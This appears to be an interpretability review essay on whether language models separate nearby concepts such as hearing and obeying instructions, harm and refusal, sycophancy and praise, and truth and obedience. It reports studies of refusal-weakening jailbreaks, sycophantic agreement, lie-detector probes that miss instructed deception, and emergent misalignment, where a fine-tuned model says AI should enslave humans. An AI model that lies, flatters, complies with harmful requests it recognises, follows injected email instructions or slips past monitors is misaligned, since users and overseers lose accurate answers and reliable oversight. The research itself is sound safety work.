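An AI assistant reading someone's email may find the instruction "forward this to everyone" in a message. It should read the instruction without carrying it out, which is roughly the difference between HEAR and OBEY. It could meet three requirements, and meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

- A probe can tell from the model's vectors whether it has only read an instruction or is about to follow it.
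- Researchers can make the model less likely to follow such instructions without making it worse at reading them.
- The model's behaviour respects the difference, so it summarises the email and forwards nothing.

To test whether one concept can change without the other, researchers often look for a direction that stands for each. They average the model's vectors over examples with the concept, then subtract the average over examples without it. They can then *steer* the model by adding a multiple of this direction while it runs:

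h′ = h + αw

Here h is the model's vector at some layer, w is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If the directions for two concepts both have length 1, a push of strength α along the first changes the reading on the second by α times the cosine between them. With a cosine of 0.9, 90% of the push carries over to the second, and with a cosine of 0.07, only 7% does. Later layers may still respond to both directions in the same way, so the cosine alone doesn't show whether the two pushes affect the model's output differently.

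The experiments below on harm, flattery and lying are direct evidence about whether these concepts are separate inside models. None of them compared its results with colexification data, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models merge the concepts that languages merge.

### Harm and refusal

Current evidence suggests that models have at least partly separate concepts for "harmful" and "something I refuse", although training a model to refuse harmful requests could produce a single concept for both. *HARC* (2026) describes how Arditi and others found a refusal direction by comparing a model's vectors just after harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A later study made the same comparison at the last word piece of the request itself and found a different direction,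 which reflects whether the request is harmful.

That later study, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by Zhao and others, also steered models along each direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction could make a model classify a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction usually made it refuse without changing that classification. Zhao and others found that some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) weaken refusal but leave the model's classification of the request as harmful largely intact.

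The separation is therefore a risk, because a model can recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. *HARC* proposes coupling the two directions to make safety training more robust. Safety here depends on linking the concepts reliably rather than keeping them apart.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal are only partly separate inside models. The refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts were geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused, both when it should and when it shouldn't. The main difference was in how the model phrased its refusals. Removing a single direction, built from a mixture of all 11 sets, suppressed every kind of refusal.

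The steering results suggest that these different directions mostly lead to the same decision, although the angles alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the model had several independent reasons for refusing. An attack that disables one kind of refusal could therefore disable others too.

### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether it is a single behaviour. Suppose a user says 18 − 12 is 5. A model that knows the answer is 6 but says 5 shows sycophantic agreement. If the user had said 6, saying 6 would be genuine agreement. Calling the user brilliant is sycophantic praise, whether or not the user's answer is right.

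In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. From about layer 30 they moved closer again. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Whether a model "merges" two concepts can therefore depend on which layer a researcher examines.

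Steering was fairly selective. Averaged over the layers, steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two by about one point at most. Steering was less selective in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering praise changed its rate by 38.8 points but also changed the rate of one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

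The direction for sycophantic agreement seems to be more specific than a direction for falsehood. It could simply represent falsehood, since the model agrees with a false claim in sycophantic agreement and a true one in genuine agreement. But then pushing the model's activations along it should also make the model reject users' correct claims, and genuine agreement barely changed. Vennemeyer and colleagues still consider the direction's relation to honesty and deception an open question.

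The differences were smaller on more realistic questions. In a harder test based on common misconceptions, steering sycophantic agreement had 4.5 times as much effect on that behaviour as on the others, and steering genuine agreement had 2.9 times as much. Before steering, the model agreed with misinformation from the user in 49.8% of its answers. This could mean that it often fails to use a distinction that its vectors contain, or that it couldn't produce the correct answers, because the test included questions that it might get wrong even without pressure from the user.

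A developer who stops a model from agreeing with false claims may not have stopped it from flattering people. A follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), reports that most such praise exaggerates the quality of the user's contribution. A test that only checks whether the model changes its position would not detect this. English uses one word, "sycophancy", for behaviours that the network largely keeps apart, although colexification might lead us to expect the network to confuse them.

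### Lies, role-play and obedience

A lie detector for a language model is usually a probe that should respond when the model states something it believes to be false. But the lies used to train the probe also differ from honest statements in other ways. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these differences the probes had learned.

Three models played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Each model answered the same questions in character and as an ordinary assistant. Removing the questions that didn't work left 8,916 responses.

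The first column of the table shows how well several probes for Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the assistant's true answers from the characters' false ones. The score is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer as more truthful than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.50. A probe could do well just by recognising the instruction to play a character, so for the second column von Klinski and colleagues put both kinds of answer after that instruction.

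The third column tests whether the probes confuse truth with obedience. For example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. A good probe should rate "(13)", which is true but has the wrong brackets, as more truthful than "[11]".

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character instruction | Truth against obedience |
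|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Paired truthful and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.03 means that the probe ranked the false but obedient answer above the true one about 97% of the time. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. These probes had apparently learned to detect something like "this is the kind of answer the model should give". That is close to CLICS's definition of CORRECT, which many languages colexify with TRUE. Although the resemblance is suggestive, the probes likely learned this because models are usually instructed or trained to be truthful, so true answers are usually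 obedient ones too.

The new probe shows that the confusion was mostly in the detectors. Its training examples included cases where the model was told to answer incorrectly, so the probe had to learn to distinguish truth from obedience, and its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising. The second column is better evidence because the probe wasn't trained on those characters. Llama's vectors evidently contain enough information to separate truth from obedience, but a carelessly trained probe doesn't pick it out.

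Other confusions may exist that nobody has found yet. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that uses the question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the obedience test but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character instruction.

Whether a detector should respond to fiction depends on its purpose. von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same false information either way. But most people wouldn't call an actor a liar, and a detector that responded to every villain would be a nuisance on a creative writing website. The new probe had the most difficulty with characters from fictional worlds.

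Honest mistakes are another concept close to lying. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a lie detector should not flag that statement, even though it is false. The experiment can't show whether the probes would flag honest mistakes, because von Klinski and colleagues removed questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong.

Models may not have a single concept of deception for a probe to find. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that models represent different forms of deception differently. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector almost perfectly recognised deception that the model was instructed to produce, but did little better than chance on some spontaneous deception. It may have learned to recognise the instruction as much as the deception.

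Safety-relevant concepts may be easier to detect in larger models. *"Did you lie?"* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors across many models and found that all four were more accurate on more capable ones. But one of them did badly with characters such as a flat-earther, so higher average accuracy doesn't mean that a detector has isolated the right concept.

### When training on bad code or bad advice spreads

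In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found an unexpected overlap between quite different kinds of bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned; for example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

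Training a model to write insecure code also encouraged it to express a desire to enslave people, which few would have expected. In a control experiment, users asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the bad behaviour did not spread. So the model was not simply confusing poor work with evil. The spread apparently depended on the meaning of the act, since giving someone flawed code without a warning is a kind of betrayal.

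Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced a stronger effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports. Up to 40% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and nearly all the answers were coherent. In a companion study, the same researchers found a direction in one of these models and removed the same direction from models trained on other kinds of bad advice. This greatly reduced the misalignment, which suggests that different kinds of training had strengthened a similar direction.

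*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders. The feature that best controlled the effect, which the researchers called a "toxic persona", was also active on text quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary model behave badly, and weakening it made the affected models behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour also largely undid the damage.

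Researchers agree that something is shared, but disagree about what it is. It could be a general concept of badness that covers flawed code, dangerous advice and cruelty. It could also be a character, meaning the model has learned to act like the sort of person who would give such answers. A general concept of badness should make the model worse at everything, including tasks where it is merely careless, while a character should bring other traits that aren't bad in themselves, such as a sarcastic tone. Betley and colleagues' control experiment fits the character explanation somewhat better, because writing the same code is weaker evidence about someone's character when a teacher asked for it.

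There is also some doubt about how closely the behaviours are tied together. Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad medical advice without behaving badly elsewhere, but only by penalising changes in its other answers. Without the penalty, training favoured bad behaviour in general, which was a more efficient and more stable solution. The model could therefore separate bad medical advice from general bad conduct, but ordinary training didn't lead it to.

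Colexification offers a possible parallel. English *bad* covers faulty code, harmful advice and wicked people, and CLICS has 37 links between BAD and WRONG. Perhaps the models learned a broad concept because people use broad words. But people would probably also expect someone who knowingly gave dangerous advice to be untrustworthy in other ways, whatever words their language had. To test the parallel, researchers could train one model on wrong but harmless answers, such as false dates for minor battles, and another on equally wrong answers that could hurt someone. If both models became malicious, they would be treating WRONG and EVIL as much more alike than people do.

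### What this means for monitoring

A monitor that detects a neighbouring concept instead of the intended one can raise false alarms or miss real cases. For example, a lie detector might flag a villain's dialogue in a novel, while one that has learned to recognise disobedience might miss a lie the model was instructed to tell. Missed cases are more dangerous because nobody will notice them without testing for them.

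Even a probe that ranks examples well may be of limited use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had a ranking score of 0.979. But when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral conversation turns, it caught only 56.8% of falsifications, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive answers caught 35.9% at the 2% setting, so the broader concept was harder to detect.

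Suppose a monitor with these rates checks 10,000 actions, of which 100 are deceptive. At the 2% setting, it will catch about 57 of them and raise about 198 false alarms on the other 9,900. More than three quarters of its alarms will therefore be false, and the share will be higher if neighbouring concepts are especially likely to trigger it.

Tools that describe a model's internal activity in words may also merge concepts that the model represents separately. This is an inference from how languages work, not an experimental finding. If such a tool reported in German that a model was representing *Sicherheit*, the reader wouldn't know whether the concept was safety from accidents or security against attackers. In English, "the right answer" could mean the true answer or the one that the user expects, a distinction that most of the lie detectors missed.

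A more specific description would usually remove the ambiguity, just as German speakers can say *Schutz vor Angriffen* ("protection against attacks"). But someone has to notice the ambiguity first, which is hardest in one's own language. Colexification data could help by showing which English words have meanings that other languages express with separate words.

### A test with monitors

Researchers could test whether monitors tend to confuse the pairs that languages colexify, starting with pairs such as HEAR and OBEY, TRUE and CORRECT, and DANGER and FEAR. Each pair would again need a control pair that is equally related but seldom colexified. OBEY and COMMAND might be a good control for HEAR and OBEY, if CLICS has enough data on both concepts.

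The researchers would write English sentences that express each concept without naming it. For HEAR without OBEY, one could be "The soldier caught every word of the order and stayed where he was." They would train a monitor for OBEY using only examples of obedience and neutral sentences, because including its neighbours would teach it the difference that the test is meant to measure. They could then calculate how much the monitor leaks:

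leak = share of alarms on the neighbouring concept − share of alarms on neutral text

If the monitor responded to 30% of the sentences about hearing and 1% of the neutral ones, the leak would be 29 percentage points. If it also responded to 30% of the sentences about giving orders, relatedness alone would explain the result. A leak of only 10 points for giving orders would suggest that something about the colexified pair makes it harder to separate.

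Researchers could use the same sentences to steer the model towards obedience and check whether it also becomes more likely to say that someone heard an order. To test its behaviour, they could ask it whether the soldier obeyed, then give it an email containing an instruction and see whether it does what the email says. Doing so would not by itself show that the model confuses HEAR with OBEY, since developers train models to follow instructions.

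The main obstacle is the shortage of data on abstract concepts. Linguists would first have to collect words for HONEST, SAFETY and SECURITY from speakers of several dozen unrelated languages. With only a few suitable pairs, the test could detect a strong tendency but would probably miss a weak one.

Testing the tools that describe internal activity would be easier. A tool could take vectors from texts about accidents and from texts about attackers, and describe each vector in both English and German. Readers who hadn't seen the texts would then guess which kind of text each description came from. If they did well with the English descriptions and badly with the German ones, the distinction must have been lost in the wording, because the vectors were the same.
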